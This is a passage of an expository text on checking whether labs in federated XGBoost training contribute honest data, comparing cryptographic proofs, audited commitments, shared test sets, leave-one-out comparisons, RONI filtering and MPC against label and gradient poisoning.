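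Gupta (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, proposes proofs for federated XGBoost histograms, which show that each participant calculated its gradients with the agreed formula and that its values lie within set limits. In a simulation with 1,000 participants, 10 percent sent gradients with reversed signs and inflated sizes. The proofs excluded all of these, and accuracy was 94.2 percent, compared with 42.1 percent without protection. The 94.2 percent figure is hard to believe, because ordinary boosted trees correctly classify only about three-quarters of the physics dataset used. The simulation also tested only errors in arithmetic, and a lab that calculated correct gradients from false labels would pass the checks.

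Commitments could still help an auditor. Each lab would commit to its table before training, and the auditor would compare a random sample of the accounts in it with the lab's logs. If lab A had mislabelled 42 of its 550 accounts, a sample of 50 would have about a 98 percent chance of including at least one of them. The auditor would also have to draw some of the sample from the lab's own systems to find accounts missing from the table. The labs would have to give the auditor access to customers' conversations and agree on how to judge borderline cases.

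### Testing what each lab contributes

A common test set would allow a check without access to the logs. Muallem and colleagues suggest measuring the accuracy of each participant's trees on such a set and investigating anyone whose accuracy drops. In their experiment, this would have exposed a participant who reversed 40 percent of its labels, but reversing 20 percent lowered accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points. An honest lab with few cases could score lower than a careful cheater. The test set would also have to stay secret from participants, since a lab that knew which cases it contained could submit accurate data for those and false data for the rest. The method also requires a separate model from each lab, which histogram training doesn't produce.

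The labs could instead train the joint model with and without lab B's data, then compare the two versions on the test set. In the original example, fast accounts score 76 percent either way. Lab B's data appears useless for this leaf only because lab A has supplied similar evidence. With this method, two labs with the same useful data might both get no credit.

The comparison can also undo the protection of secure aggregation. Anyone who sees the joint sums with and without lab B can subtract one from the other to get lab B's own sums, which reveal its counts. Publishing only the two models would hide the sums, but lab A could still try to infer the counts from the leaf numbers.

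RONI, short for "reject on negative impact", applies a similar method to individual records, leaving out training data that makes a model worse on trusted examples. In *FortiNIDS*, false labels reduced a random forest's accuracy from 99.5 to 91.8 percent and caused false alarms for more than 20 percent of harmless cases. RONI raised accuracy to 96.8 percent and reduced false alarms to below 7 percent. The test used data held in one place, so it doesn't show how to filter records that must stay hidden.

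The labs could run the whole comparison inside MPC and reveal only whether each lab's data improved the model by an agreed amount. With three labs, this would take four training runs instead of one. Rivals would still learn from a negative answer that a lab either had little to add or had supplied bad data, though not which.
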